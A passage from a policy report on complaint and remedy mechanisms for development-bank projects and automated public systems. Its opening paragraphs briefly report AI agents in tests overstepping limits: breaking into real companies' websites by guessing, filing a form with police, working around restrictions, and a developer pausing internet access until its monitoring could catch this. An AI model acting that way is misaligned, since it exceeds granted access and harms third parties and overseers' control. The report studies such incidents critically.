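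People affected by AI agents are also less likely to notice the harm than the families in Uganda, who knew the workers and could see what was happening. The Philadelphia police had only an anonymous form, with nothing to show that a machine had filled it in. Developers could make such incidents easier to trace by having their test agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, though an agent that works around other restrictions might not always do so.

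Public reports by one company can prompt others to look for similar problems. Members of Congress noted in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Kim likewise ordered a check of similar projects after the failure in Uganda. Incident reports should therefore be made public quickly, with security details removed. California's plan to publish anonymized summaries once a year would be too slow to prompt such checks.

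Companies may not volunteer information about incidents. Bot Mutiny cites a report by The Verge that Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites by guessing during a test in May. Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Anthropic's response to its own findings was stronger than the Bank's first response in Uganda. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. It also built tools that blocked every case in its report when it tested them, but this is a weak test because the company already knew what those cases looked like. In Uganda, work resumed after the contractor changed its project manager, even though problems remained. Anthropic can likewise decide for itself when its monitoring is good enough. The Ugandan case suggests that someone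 outside the project should decide when to lift a suspension.

### Reassessment after a model update

A developer can replace the model behind a benefits system overnight, whereas a road changes slowly after it opens. After a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the EU Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the developer planned and covered in the first assessment do not count. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified frontier model. Canadian departments must update their assessments when a system's functions or scope change.

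Smaller updates can still do harm. Suppose an update raises a benefits system's rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to 3%. If officials recheck 500 claims from eligible people, they should expect about 10 errors before the update and 15 after it. Chance alone commonly shifts these counts by three or four, so officials could easily miss the change. With 3,000 claims they would expect about 60 errors before and 90 after, a much clearer difference, but by then the office may have wrongly refused many people.

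Testing the update before using it would be safer. The office could keep a set of 3,000 past claims that experienced officers have checked carefully, and run both versions of the system on them. Officials would then need to examine only the claims on which the two versions disagree. They would have to refresh the set as benefit rules and applicants change, and keep it from the developer so that nobody trains the model on it.

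The office can run this test only if it knows an update is coming, so the purchase contract should require the developer to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until the office finishes testing.

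## How a complaint is received and investigated

In the Fort Portal road project, the World Bank dealt with the abuse of girls only after local people complained. People affected by a bank's project can complain to the client's project-level grievance mechanism or to the bank's independent accountability mechanism (IAM).

The client's mechanism is usually the better choice for small problems. If a clerk has left a family off a payment list, an official in the same town can correct the list within days. But if a family thinks the roads agency undervalued its house, the agency has to judge its own valuation. People may also fear that officials will punish them for complaining.

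Since 2015 World Bank management has also run a Grievance Redress Service, which takes complaints to the Bank's project teams. It handled 211 admissible cases in 2020. *How the World Bank’s Dispute Resolution Services Should Benefit Affected Persons* (2024), a legal study, finds that the service settles fairly simple disputes but is weaker on controversial ones, partly because it is not independent of management. The Inspection Panel receives complaints about seven or eight projects a year, roughly 3% of those under way, and investigates two or three of them.

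### The Inspection Panel's procedure

People can write to the Panel in their own language and do not need to cite Bank policies. The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) set six conditions for an investigation:

- at least two people in the borrowing country share the complaint, which a local representative may file for them
- they claim that a serious breach of Bank policy has harmed them or probably will
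- somebody has already raised the problem with Bank management, and they consider its response inadequate
- the complaint is not about procurement, meaning how the project buys goods and services
- the complaint arrives in time
- the Panel has not already dealt with the matter, unless there is new evidence

Complainants do not have to try the client's mechanism first. Once they have filed, the procedure runs as follows:

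| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | People send a signed complaint | Up to 15 months after the loan closes; for projects approved before 8 September 2020, before the loan closes and before the Bank has paid out 95% of it |
| Registration | The Panel checks the basic facts | 15 business days |
| Management response | Management defends its conduct or admits failures | 21 business days |
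| Eligibility | The Panel usually visits, then recommends whether to investigate | 21 business days |
| Board decision | The recommendation passes unless a director asks for a discussion | Normally 10 business days |
| Choice of route | Complainants and borrower decide whether to try mediation | 30 business days |
| Dispute resolution | Mediators work with both sides, if both agree | One year, plus six months if both want it |
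| Compliance review | The Panel investigates if there is no mediation or it fails | Six weeks to publish a plan, then about six months |
| Action plan | Management responds to the findings | Six weeks |
| Report to the board | Directors consider the findings and vote on the plan | The Bank publishes both within two weeks of the meeting |

When the Panel assesses eligibility, it considers whether the harm is serious, whether the project could plausibly have caused it, and whether management is already dealing with it properly. At this stage, it cannot give an opinion on whether the Bank broke its rules. If directors discuss the recommendation, they may debate only the six conditions. The Panel cannot halt construction, but it can warn the board of urgent danger.

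Nominally, a complaint that goes straight to investigation takes a little over a year, and one that first fails in mediation can take more than two and a half. Complainants may read the findings before the board meets, but they can see the full report only on paper, in the Bank's country office, for two consecutive days, and they may not copy it. This access is meant to help them discuss the action plan with management, but that is hard to do from memory.

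Either side can refuse mediation. In March 2026 the parties to a complaint about a forest project refused it, according to the World Bank's *Uganda* (2026) case update.

The CAO, which covers the World Bank Group's private-sector projects, has more open rules. Under its 2021 policy, one person can file a complaint without approaching the IFC first. The CAO then discusses the complaint with both sides for up to 90 business days, with a possible extension, and they can choose mediation at that point. It can decide to investigate without the board's approval.

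On 8 June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO. According to the World Bank (2026), the existing rules apply in the meantime, and a principle of "non-regression" will guide the new ones. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) criticizes the boards for approving the merger before anyone had written the new rules. If the merged body required two complainants for private-sector projects too, for example, it would be harder to use than the CAO is now.

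### The Lubigi drainage channel

In 2014 the Bank approved $175 million for roads and drains in Kampala, Uganda's capital, where floods often affect more than 170,000 people. The planned works included a wider Lubigi channel across land in the Kawaala area. The city authority's 2017 resettlement plan listed nobody on that stretch.

On 3 December 2020, officials gave residents notices to remove "illegal structures" within 28 days. Residents say excavators and armed police arrived at about six the next morning and destroyed homes and crops. The residents did not oppose the channel and were willing to move, but they wanted fair compensation.

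Witness Radio, a Ugandan advocacy group, wrote to the Bank in January 2021 and, according to the complaint, got no reply. Bank staff met the residents in March, after the legal charity Accountability Counsel had intervened. The residents complained to the Panel on 17 June, when the Bank had paid out 79% of the loan. By late August it had paid out about 92%, so if the residents had waited a few more months, the loan would probably have passed the 95% limit.

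The Panel registered the complaint on 26 July, and management responded on 24 August. The World Bank's *Management Response to Request for Inspection Panel Review* (2021) denied that the project had evicted anyone. Management said the notices came from separate enforcement of wetland and public health laws, and that the residents had moved in after the resettlement plan. The city would compensate them anyway, under a supplementary plan. Management considered such problems common in crowded cities and said projects typically resolve them through the resettlement plan and the project-level complaint mechanism. Management invited anyone left out to complain through that mechanism.

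Residents said that the city had handpicked the mechanism's local grievance committee and that it had handled no complaints. Management conceded that the first committee had not been set up properly but said that residents had elected a new one in February. The Inspection Panel interviewed more than 20 residents online for its *Report and Recommendation on a Request for Inspection* (2021). They were generally unaware of any committee, and some were afraid to complain. Thirteen said they had lived there since before the November 2016 cut-off date, and others in the community supplied rent receipts and land agreements.

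The Panel recommended an investigation on 4 October, and the board approved it on 20 October. On 2 December the residents and the city chose mediation instead, making theirs the first case for the Bank's new Dispute Resolution Service. The residents were at first uncomfortable meeting officials in person, so the mediators arranged online meetings that hid their identities. Surveyors later re-marked the channel while residents watched, and an independent expert reviewed how the city had valued the land. The parties signed a confidential agreement on 31 May 2023, after negotiating until the last day allowed, according to the World Bank's *Notice of Dispute Resolution Agreement* (2023). The Inspection Panel's *Closing Memorandum* (2023) ended the case on 5 June.

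The agreement raised the price of land to reflect the years since the first valuation, including for people who had already been paid. The city promised to pay by 30 June 2023, then asked for two extensions and missed those dates too. In March 2025 it reported that it had processed every payment but one. 143 people received money, according to the World Bank Dispute Resolution Service's *Follow-up Report* (2025). The service's staff had to follow more than 140 individual cases for almost two years after the signing. Without that work, many people would probably have waited longer.

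The residents' advisers were less satisfied. In Accountability Counsel's *Response by Advisers of Project Affected Peoples to the DRS Follow-Up Report* (2025), they wrote that dirty water still flooded homes and that nobody had set up a program to restore livelihoods, though the city had held three information sessions on farming and loans. They also said government security officials attended the signing and residents felt pressure to sign that day. Anyone who wanted compensation had to sign individually, and the service had told residents that the Panel could not take up anything the agreement left unresolved.

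The money was a real gain, and the Panel could not have ordered the city to pay it. But because the agreement closed the case, nobody established who had been living on the land in 2016 or whether the Bank had broken its rules. Under the Panel's November 2025 procedures, eligible issues that an agreement leaves out should return to the Panel. However, the board's governing resolution, which prevails if the two conflict, still treats a case as closed once the parties sign, so complainants cannot yet be sure the new rule will protect them.

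### What keeps people from complaining

Many people affected by a project do not know that a development bank is involved. A family living along a new road sees the contractor's trucks but not the loan documents, which are on a website in English. *How to complain about a project funded by the World Bank Group*, a guide for communities from accountability.tools, directs readers to project databases and suggests asking the Panel if those do not help.

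Eligibility rules exclude some complaints. In Kawaala, some residents blamed an earlier phase of the drainage work, which had closed in 2013. Management considered that phase ineligible for the Panel's review, while Accountability Counsel (2021) argued that both phases were one project. In Ecuador, the Panel declined to investigate a Bank-supported census project that, according to Bank Information Center's *World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*, caused Afro-Ecuadorian and Indigenous people to lose their social benefits. Many complaints about AI will concern harm of this kind, which comes from data rather than construction.

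Language and cost are further obstacles. The Panel accepts complaints in any language but works in English. Residents of Kawaala said city officials had asked them to sign English documents that some could not read, so the mediators had everything translated into Luganda. Under the World Bank's (2025) resolution, management may publicize the complaints bodies but may not fund complainants, who sometimes need advice for years.

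Civil society groups fill much of this gap. They find out who finances a project, draft the complaint and explain the choice between mediation and investigation. A foreign group can formally represent complainants only if no suitable local representative is available and the board agrees, so most act as advisers. In Kawaala, however, the advisers say confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the final agreement. Accountability Counsel (2024) also objected that the mediation service had published no summary, which made it hard to check whether the city was keeping its promises. Groups also choose which communities to help, so people without contacts in them may never file.

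Retaliation is the most serious obstacle. While assessing the Kawaala complaint, the Panel heard allegations of escalating threats and intimidation. In 2015 Ethiopia used its anti-terrorism law to charge Omot Agwa, a pastor who had interpreted for the Panel.

The Panel first issued guidelines on retaliation in 2016. If complainants ask, it keeps their names secret from management and the borrower. Country offices must forward complaints to the Panel unopened. Staff in Kampala had opened the complaint from Bigodi. In the Kawaala case, Bank management also raised the threats with the Ugandan government at the highest level. But secrecy helps little when officials can guess which families complained, and the Bank had little of the Kawaala loan left to withhold. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Approves Investigation Into Community Concerns of Forced Eviction* reported that residents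 feared losing any chance of a result once the project closed.

### Complaint channels for AI

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a common standard for complaint channels outside the courts. Principle 31 lists eight criteria. The last applies only to channels that a company or project runs itself, so the table below applies the other seven to two European channels. These are complaints to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, and appeals to the independent bodies that settle disputes with online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

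| Criterion | Meaning | Article 85 complaint | Platform dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust it, and it answers for fair conduct | A public authority | A regulator certifies it; platforms pay most of the fees |
| Accessible | Users know of it and get help with obstacles | Anyone may complain | Free or nearly free for users |
| Predictable | Clear steps and time limits | The Act sets no deadline | 90 days, or 180 in complex cases |
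| Equitable | Fair access to information and advice | Article 86 gives some people an explanation | Platforms must give reasons for their decisions |
| Transparent | Parties hear about progress; the public sees results | The Act does not require a reasoned reply | Annual report to the regulator |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | The Act promises the complainant no remedy | Decisions do not bind the platform |
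| Source of learning | Complaints help prevent later harm | Authorities must take complaints into account | Regulators report on recurring problems |
| Based on dialogue | The operator consults users on design and results | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Article 85 is therefore closer to a tip line than to the Panel's procedure. National authorities can and should set their own deadlines and reply to complainants. Under EU data protection law, a person can already go to court if the authority does not update them on their complaint within three months.

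Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A benefits office might have to tell a claimant that software had scored her claim as risky because of two unexplained deposits, and that an officer had relied on the score. She could then show that the deposits were loans. But Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, and it will probably be of little use before the high-risk rules apply.

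To get a new decision, she has to appeal to the deployer. This appeal is the nearest AI equivalent of the project-level mechanism. M-25-21, the US budget office's memo, directs agencies to offer human review and appeal where appropriate. In American health insurance, appeals often succeed but few people file them. According to the research group KFF, insurers in Medicare Advantage, which covers older people through private plans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of those. The figures do not separate refusals that involved software from those that didn't, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Even so, a low number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are sound.

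Online platforms, which rely heavily on software to remove posts, have the most experience with large numbers of complaints. Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. In 2023 the board received nearly 400,000 appeals, decided just over 50 cases and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. The board picks difficult cases, so the 90% figure is not Meta's general error rate. Its rulings can expose faulty rules, as Inspection Panel investigations can, but they cover very few of the appeals it receives.

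The EU's dispute bodies take more ordinary cases. According to the European Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Some of these were defaults, in which the platform had not sent the body the disputed post.

An AI complaints system needs both individual appeals and outside investigations. A wrongly refused claimant cannot wait 15 months for an investigation, and a thousand separate appeals may never reveal the fault that caused them. The development banks' experience also strongly supports letting people go to the outside body without first appealing to the deployer, at least when the appeal process does not work or they fear the deployer.

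### People who do not know that AI affected them

Platform users complain in large numbers partly because they know what happened. They can see that their post is gone, and EU law requires the platform to explain why and to disclose any automated decision. But a job applicant screened out by a hiring tool may hear nothing, and a benefits office may refuse a claim without mentioning that it used software.

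Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Canada requires public notice for every system above its lowest impact level. In the United States, a 2024 budget office memo required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, but M-25-21, which replaced it, dropped that requirement.

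Notice works only if deployers give it. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools and publish bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing notice does not prove a breach. In December 2025, New York State's auditors reported that the city agency enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the agency had found one problem.

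A notice should also arrive when the person has a reason to use it. A sentence in a privacy policy is easy to miss. A refusal letter could state what the software did, how to appeal and the deadline for appealing.

Representatives can complain when the people affected know too little or are too afraid to do so themselves. Under Article 85, any organization with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, whereas the Panel's rules require it to find two victims first. In 2020 Dutch civil society groups and a trade union also won a court ruling against SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag possible fraud. The government had refused to disclose how its risk model worked, so an individual would have struggled to show how the model had affected them.

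Authorities can also investigate without a complaint. The World Bank's board can order the Panel to investigate, and the CAO's head can start a review, as happened with Ficohsa, the Honduran bank that lent to the palm oil company Dinant. Farmers in conflict with Dinant were unlikely to complain about the IFC's investment in Ficohsa because they had little reason to know about it. People refused a job or a benefit may know just as little about the software involved. One case is not enough to show how often such investigations succeed, but together with the New York audit it is a good reason to give AI authorities the power and staff to open their own investigations. The authorities should choose some systems at random, since a system may draw no complaints only because people do not know about it.

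## Remedy: what complainants have received and who pays

A family may get no money even after an investigation confirms that a project ruined their harvest, because someone still has to promise a remedy and then deliver it. For most of the complaint system's history, nobody counted how often remedies were promised and delivered.

### What 2,270 complaints produced

Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?*, published in 2025, is the first attempt at a full count. It covers 2,270 complaints filed with 16 independent accountability mechanisms (IAMs) through 2022. The researchers read the public investigation reports, action plans and mediated agreements and recorded every commitment, meaning an explicit promise by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent harm. They sorted the commitments by type, such as cash, land or a change in bank procedure, and by status,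 such as completed or canceled. They also held 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints, mostly with complainants and the groups that helped them.

The main count leaves out open complaints and those to the European Investment Bank, which published too little about its results:

| Stage | Complaints | Share of closed complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Closed complaints analyzed | 1,796 | 100% |
| Eligible | 448 | 25% |
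| At least one public commitment | 255 | 14% |
| At least one commitment reported complete | 174 | 10% |

Most complaints fail at the eligibility stage, before anyone has examined the harm. Some should fail, for example because they concern a project the bank does not finance. Of the complaints that reached the end of an investigation or mediation, more than 80% produced at least one commitment.

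The study's summary gives the share of eligible complaints that led to at least one completed commitment as 31%, but its main text gives 43%, or 193 of 448. The 193 include complaints that IAMs later merged with others, which may explain part of the gap, but Accountability Counsel does not reconcile the two rates. Dividing the 174 in the table by 448 gives 39%. By any of these figures, most eligible complaints did not lead to a single completed commitment. The figures also count all commitments equally, whether for a training course or a new village.

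Of the 1,758 commitments in the data, banks and clients had completed 900, or 51%. They had canceled 6% and left another 12% unfinished when monitoring ended. The rest were still in progress or had no known status.

Accountability Counsel represents complainants and campaigns for stronger IAMs, so it is not neutral. But its choice of interviewees may have made the results look better, because most had help from a civil society group and the researchers avoided people whom an interview might retraumatize. The count, however, omits informal solutions reached outside an investigation or mediation.

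Completion rates also often rely on management's own reports. World Bank management reported completing 69% of the commitments that followed complaints to the Inspection Panel. The rate was 50% for commitments that followed complaints to the CAO, which checks the IFC's work itself. More of the CAO commitments were still in progress, which could explain some of the gap, but the Bank's higher rate may also reflect management assessing its own work.

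### What investigations and mediation each deliver

The two routes for a complaint lead to very different promises:

| Commitment | From compliance review | From mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the bank's procedures | 169 | 7 |
| Guidance notes and manuals | 93 | 1 |
| Staff training | 37 | 2 |
| Cash | 19 | 50 |
| Community infrastructure | 13 | 25 |
| Education | 2 | 17 |
| Housing | 2 | 9 |

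A compliance review examines the bank, so the resulting action plan mostly changes how the bank works. Mediation includes the client, which usually controls the land and the compensation budget and can agree to give complainants some of that land or money. New bank procedures may protect people near later projects, which several interviewees said they wanted, but those procedures do not restore the livelihood of a family that has already lost its field.

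Banks also completed a larger share of commitments on their own internal operations (61%) than on compensation (46%) or livelihoods (40%). A bank can issue a guidance note by itself, whereas compensation usually depends on a client that may not want to pay. In almost three decades of complaints, the researchers found 35 completed commitments to provide cash and eight to provide land. One commitment can cover hundreds of people, so these figures do not show how many people received cash or land.

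Complaints supported by a civil society group had an average of four completed commitments, compared with two and a half for other complaints. The groups may choose stronger cases, so their help may not account for the whole difference. Most interviewees said their remedy was incomplete, but they would complain again because they had few alternatives.

### Olkaria: a plan that management calls complete

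More than ten years ago, the Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya, financed by the World Bank and the European Investment Bank, moved Maasai villagers to unfamiliar land. The Inspection Panel confirmed several failures in the resettlement, and the residents then entered mediation with the banks. The World Bank wrote a management action plan (MAP) and later reported that it had carried out every action in it. It described other promises by its client, the power company KenGen, as "beyond the MAP and the Bank's oversight".

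Management had counted five new houses for families that the original plan had missed. But residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families needed houses, and that the five were inadequate and made it harder to travel and earn a living. They also alleged that the client had paid people 40,000 shillings each, about $310 at the 2026 rate, to say the plan was complete.

The bribery allegation rests on a few interviews, but an outsider with a list of the families could settle the dispute about houses by visiting. The Panel had no mandate to do that. Management has reported on its own action plans since 2016, according to the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). Since 2020, the board has been able to let the Panel verify some plans, case by case.

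### Bridge International Academies

In 2013 and 2016, the IFC invested a total of $13.5 million in the owner of Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools. At the time of the first investment, Bridge had 211 schools and about 57,000 pupils in Kenya. In February 2020, CAO staff were in Kenya for another complaint about the schools when community members told them that teachers had sexually abused pupils. The CAO's head opened a separate case that September without waiting for a complaint about the abuse.

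According to CAO's *Kenya* case page, the IFC did not consider the risk of child sexual abuse before investing, and afterward it failed to monitor the risk regularly or deal with it properly. CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026) reports 23 incidents known to the IFC, 22 of which took place while the IFC was supposed to be supervising its investment. The IFC gave up its direct stake in March 2022, about a year and a half before CAO finished investigating.

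The CAO also accused IFC staff of ignoring reports of abuse and interfering with its investigation, according to Devex's *World Bank's Banga apologizes to kids sexually abused at Bridge schools*. The IFC and Bridge had signed a non-disclosure agreement, which Bank Information Center's *What does the Bridge Academies case show* calls an attempt to cover up the abuse. IFC management largely accepted the CAO's findings but said it had improved its supervision after the CAO alerted it in 2020. In March 2024 the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, apologized and promised an independent investigation, according to Devex's *What comes after World Bank's apology for child sex abuse*.

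The CAO had recommended that survivors be able to claim counseling, health care, legal help and, where appropriate, financial compensation. Under the plan its board approved that March, the IFC will pay for three to ten years for services for survivors of child sexual abuse in the Kenyan counties where Bridge has operated. The plan includes no compensation, and survivors can receive cash only to help them use the services, for example to cover fares or lost wages. It was the first IFC action plan to commit the IFC to fund remedial action directly, according to the *Kenya* page of Inclusive Development International, which supports the survivors.

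There is a good argument for helping every survivor in these counties, because survivors don't have to prove they were abused at a Bridge school, and the local services may continue after the IFC's money runs out. But former Bridge pupils will receive nothing for the IFC's part in what happened to them.

By July 2026, more than two years after the board's decision, the main program had not started, although it was planned for May. The IFC had outlined a three-year, $12 million program and chosen two UN agencies, UNFPA and UNICEF, to run it. It had meanwhile offered help to four former pupils who had complained in 2023, but the CAO rated that help "Not Effective". At first, the survivors reached a different counselor each time they called. The service provider then asked two of them for business plans without giving them enough guidance.

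Three of the four survivors attended a one-day financial literacy course and each received a $309 grant. The fourth had left her education to take a job with no days off, so she missed both. The IFC corrected some of the problems, including the changing counselors, and a second provider has promised to pay for the survivors' further education. These problems arose with only four people, all known to the IFC by name, and they could be much worse in a program open to thousands.

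### Tata Mundra and *Jam v. IFC*

Complainants who get little remedy from a development bank might try to sue it, but these banks have traditionally claimed immunity. Fishers and farmers near the Tata Mundra coal plant in Gujarat, India, challenged that immunity in the United States. The IFC had lent $450 million for the plant. After a fishworkers' association complained in 2011, the CAO confirmed many of its concerns, including the failure to consult fishing families properly. IFC management disputed much of the report, and in 2015 the CAO found that the IFC had still not adequately addressed the main findings.

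Budha Ismail Jam and other residents sued the IFC in Washington that year. They argued that the IFC had negligently failed to enforce the environmental conditions in its loan contract. Two lower courts ruled that the IFC was almost completely immune. In February 2019, the US Supreme Court disagreed, seven to one. It held that a 1945 law gives international organizations the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue in American courts over some of their commercial activities.

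The residents still lost. Such a suit needs a close enough connection to the United States, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that this one was essentially about how the plant operated in India. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. No court decided whether the IFC had been negligent. Lawyers can still try to base a case on decisions a bank made in Washington, but the ruling makes this hard when the damage occurred abroad.

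The plant's owner also repaid its loan, after which the IFC never fully addressed the harm, according to Accountability Counsel. Interviewees described early exits in six of the 25 complaints they discussed. In a separate case, over the Reventazón dam in Costa Rica, the CAO judged the IFC's response unsatisfactory but stopped monitoring, partly because the IFC no longer had an investment there.

### Ways to pay for a remedy

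The client should usually pay first, because it caused the harm and paying gives it a reason to be more careful next time. But a client can go bankrupt, repay its loan early or refuse. The bank is the next candidate to pay, especially where its own failures contributed to the harm. Banks rarely pay, although in 2020 the Australian commercial bank ANZ agreed to give up its gross profit from a loan to a Cambodian sugar company to help families the company's plantation had displaced.

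OHCHR's *Remedy in Development Finance* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office, considers several ways to have money ready before harm occurs. The table applies them to the $100 million road on the edge of the capital, with $2 million set aside:

| Arrangement | How it could work on the road | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency fund | The project budget includes $2 million for unexpected harm | The government may spend it on cost overruns |
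| Escrow | The government deposits $2 million with a third party, which pays families when a reviewer confirms harm | The money sits idle if nothing goes wrong |
| Guarantee or letter of credit | A commercial bank promises to pay up to $2 million if the government does not | The government pays a fee, and the bank may dispute a claim |
| Insurance | An insurer covers accidents such as a landslide from the works | Policies usually exclude expected harm, such as displacement |
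| Trust fund | Donors or the development bank give money to trustees for the families | It depends on donors and can take years to set up |
| Standing fund | The development bank charges every loan a little and pays wherever a client has failed to | Clients may take less care if the fund pays for their mistakes |

Pooling the risk greatly reduces the cost. Suppose a bank makes 300 loans of this size a year, and six projects each cause $2 million of harm that the client does not repair. Putting $2 million in escrow for every project would tie up $600 million to pay $12 million in claims. A standing fund could raise that $12 million by charging each loan $40,000, or 0.04% of its value. The fund would also need a reserve for bad years and a contractual right to recover its payments from the client, so that careless clients still bear the cost.

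### The IFC's framework for remedial action

According to IFC (2025), the IFC and MIGA, which insures investors, were the first development finance institutions to set out a general approach to remedy. Their boards approved it on 3 April 2025 for a three-year trial. The framework makes clients responsible for repairing harm and covering the cost (IFC/MIGA 2025). The two institutions may put pressure on clients and may pay for "enabling activities", such as an independent study of the damage, technical help or a job training center. They describe any such contribution as voluntary and not an admission of duty.

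The framework does not rule out compensation but gives reasons to avoid it. Clients might neglect their own duties if the IFC paid. Large claims could damage the institutions' finances and invite more lawsuits. The IFC might also avoid risky projects in the poorest countries, where people most need investment.

A right to recover money from clients would answer the first objection, and a cap on payments would limit the second. The third is harder to answer, because patients would suffer too if the IFC declined to finance a hospital in a country recovering from war for fear of having to pay compensation. But currently, affected families bear much of the harm from the risks the IFC takes.

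Bank Information Center's *Will IFC’s Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?*, published in June 2026, objects that the framework excludes closed projects. The IFC and MIGA missed a six-month deadline to choose performance indicators and were still discussing them in August 2026, according to Bank Information Center's *BIC proposes Key Performance Indicators*. It is therefore too early to say whether the framework has brought anyone a remedy. The IFC can also act without admitting fault. In June 2026, its board approved a plan for 18 complainants in a case about Cambodian microfinance but found no breach of policy (IFC (2026)).

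### Robodebt

Governments have paid far more for the errors of automated benefit systems than development banks have usually paid complainants. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took the annual income in people's tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported earning while on benefits. The scheme did not use machine learning.

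Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while he received benefits. The system averaged his annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when he had no work. It then calculated that he had been overpaid and issued a debt. To disprove it, he had to find old payslips, sometimes from several years earlier.

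The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people this way and collected about A$751 million of it. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The A$112 million, shared among roughly 400,000 people, came to less than A$300 each before legal costs.

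A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in 2023 that officials had gone ahead despite advice that the scheme might be illegal. Members of the class action then challenged their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Besides the refund, the two settlements total A$587 million, or about 78 cents for every dollar the government had wrongly collected. These claimants had a court that could rule on the debts and an inquiry that could obtain internal documents, whereas the residents near Tata Mundra never obtained a ruling on negligence.

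### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats. It could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, software that learned from past cases helped choose which applications officials should check, using whether an applicant was Dutch as one indicator of risk. But officials and courts were responsible for the all-or-nothing repayments, so better software would not have prevented most of the financial ruin.

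Shortly before it resigned over the scandal in January 2021, the government promised each recognized victim at least €30,000. The state later cancelled many debts and also paid the victims' children. Parents with larger losses could ask for more, but examining those claims took years.

In 2020 the government had set aside about €500 million, but its later estimates exceeded €5 billion. The basic payment of €30,000 to roughly 40,000 parents accounts for about €1.2 billion of this. Much of the rest is for additional damages, debts, family support and the cost of examining claims. The Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data, but a fine on a public body goes to the state, not the parents.

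Fixed payments were a good idea because most families could get money without first proving every loss. Before deploying a system, an agency could likewise set a minimum payment for each type of error and create a separate process for people who lost more. Compensating the first few hundred victims this way would cost much less than waiting until after ten years of mistakes.

### Who is liable for AI harm in Europe

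In the Dutch and Australian cases, taxpayers paid because the state had run the systems. When a company developed the system, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive offers a new way to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so if a defect causes harm, the manufacturer must pay even if it was not negligent. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

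The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules would help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, since the patient could hardly inspect the model.

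The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover someone who has only lost income or suffered discrimination. A claimant wrongly refused $600 a month or a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would usually have no claim under it.

A second proposal would have helped more of these people. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including some claims of discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. This would have made existing rights to compensation easier to use, though it would not have created rights where national law gave none. In February 2025 the Commission announced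 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Critics had called the directive unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules.

The refused claimant can still appeal, sue the agency under national law, or seek damages under EU data protection law if the agency handled her data unlawfully. Each route requires her to find out what went wrong, and a lawyer may cost more than she has lost. Group claims such as the one over Robodebt deal with the cost, but only if someone discovers the common fault.

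Outside Europe, ordinary law already makes some deployers pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Setting money aside before deployment

The development banks' experience strongly suggests that a complaints body without the power to order payment will mostly secure new procedures rather than compensation. The evidence for a standing fund to pay complainants is much weaker, because no large development bank seems to have tried one for all its projects. But any AI deployer can decide in advance who will pay, how much, and who will judge whether a payment is due.

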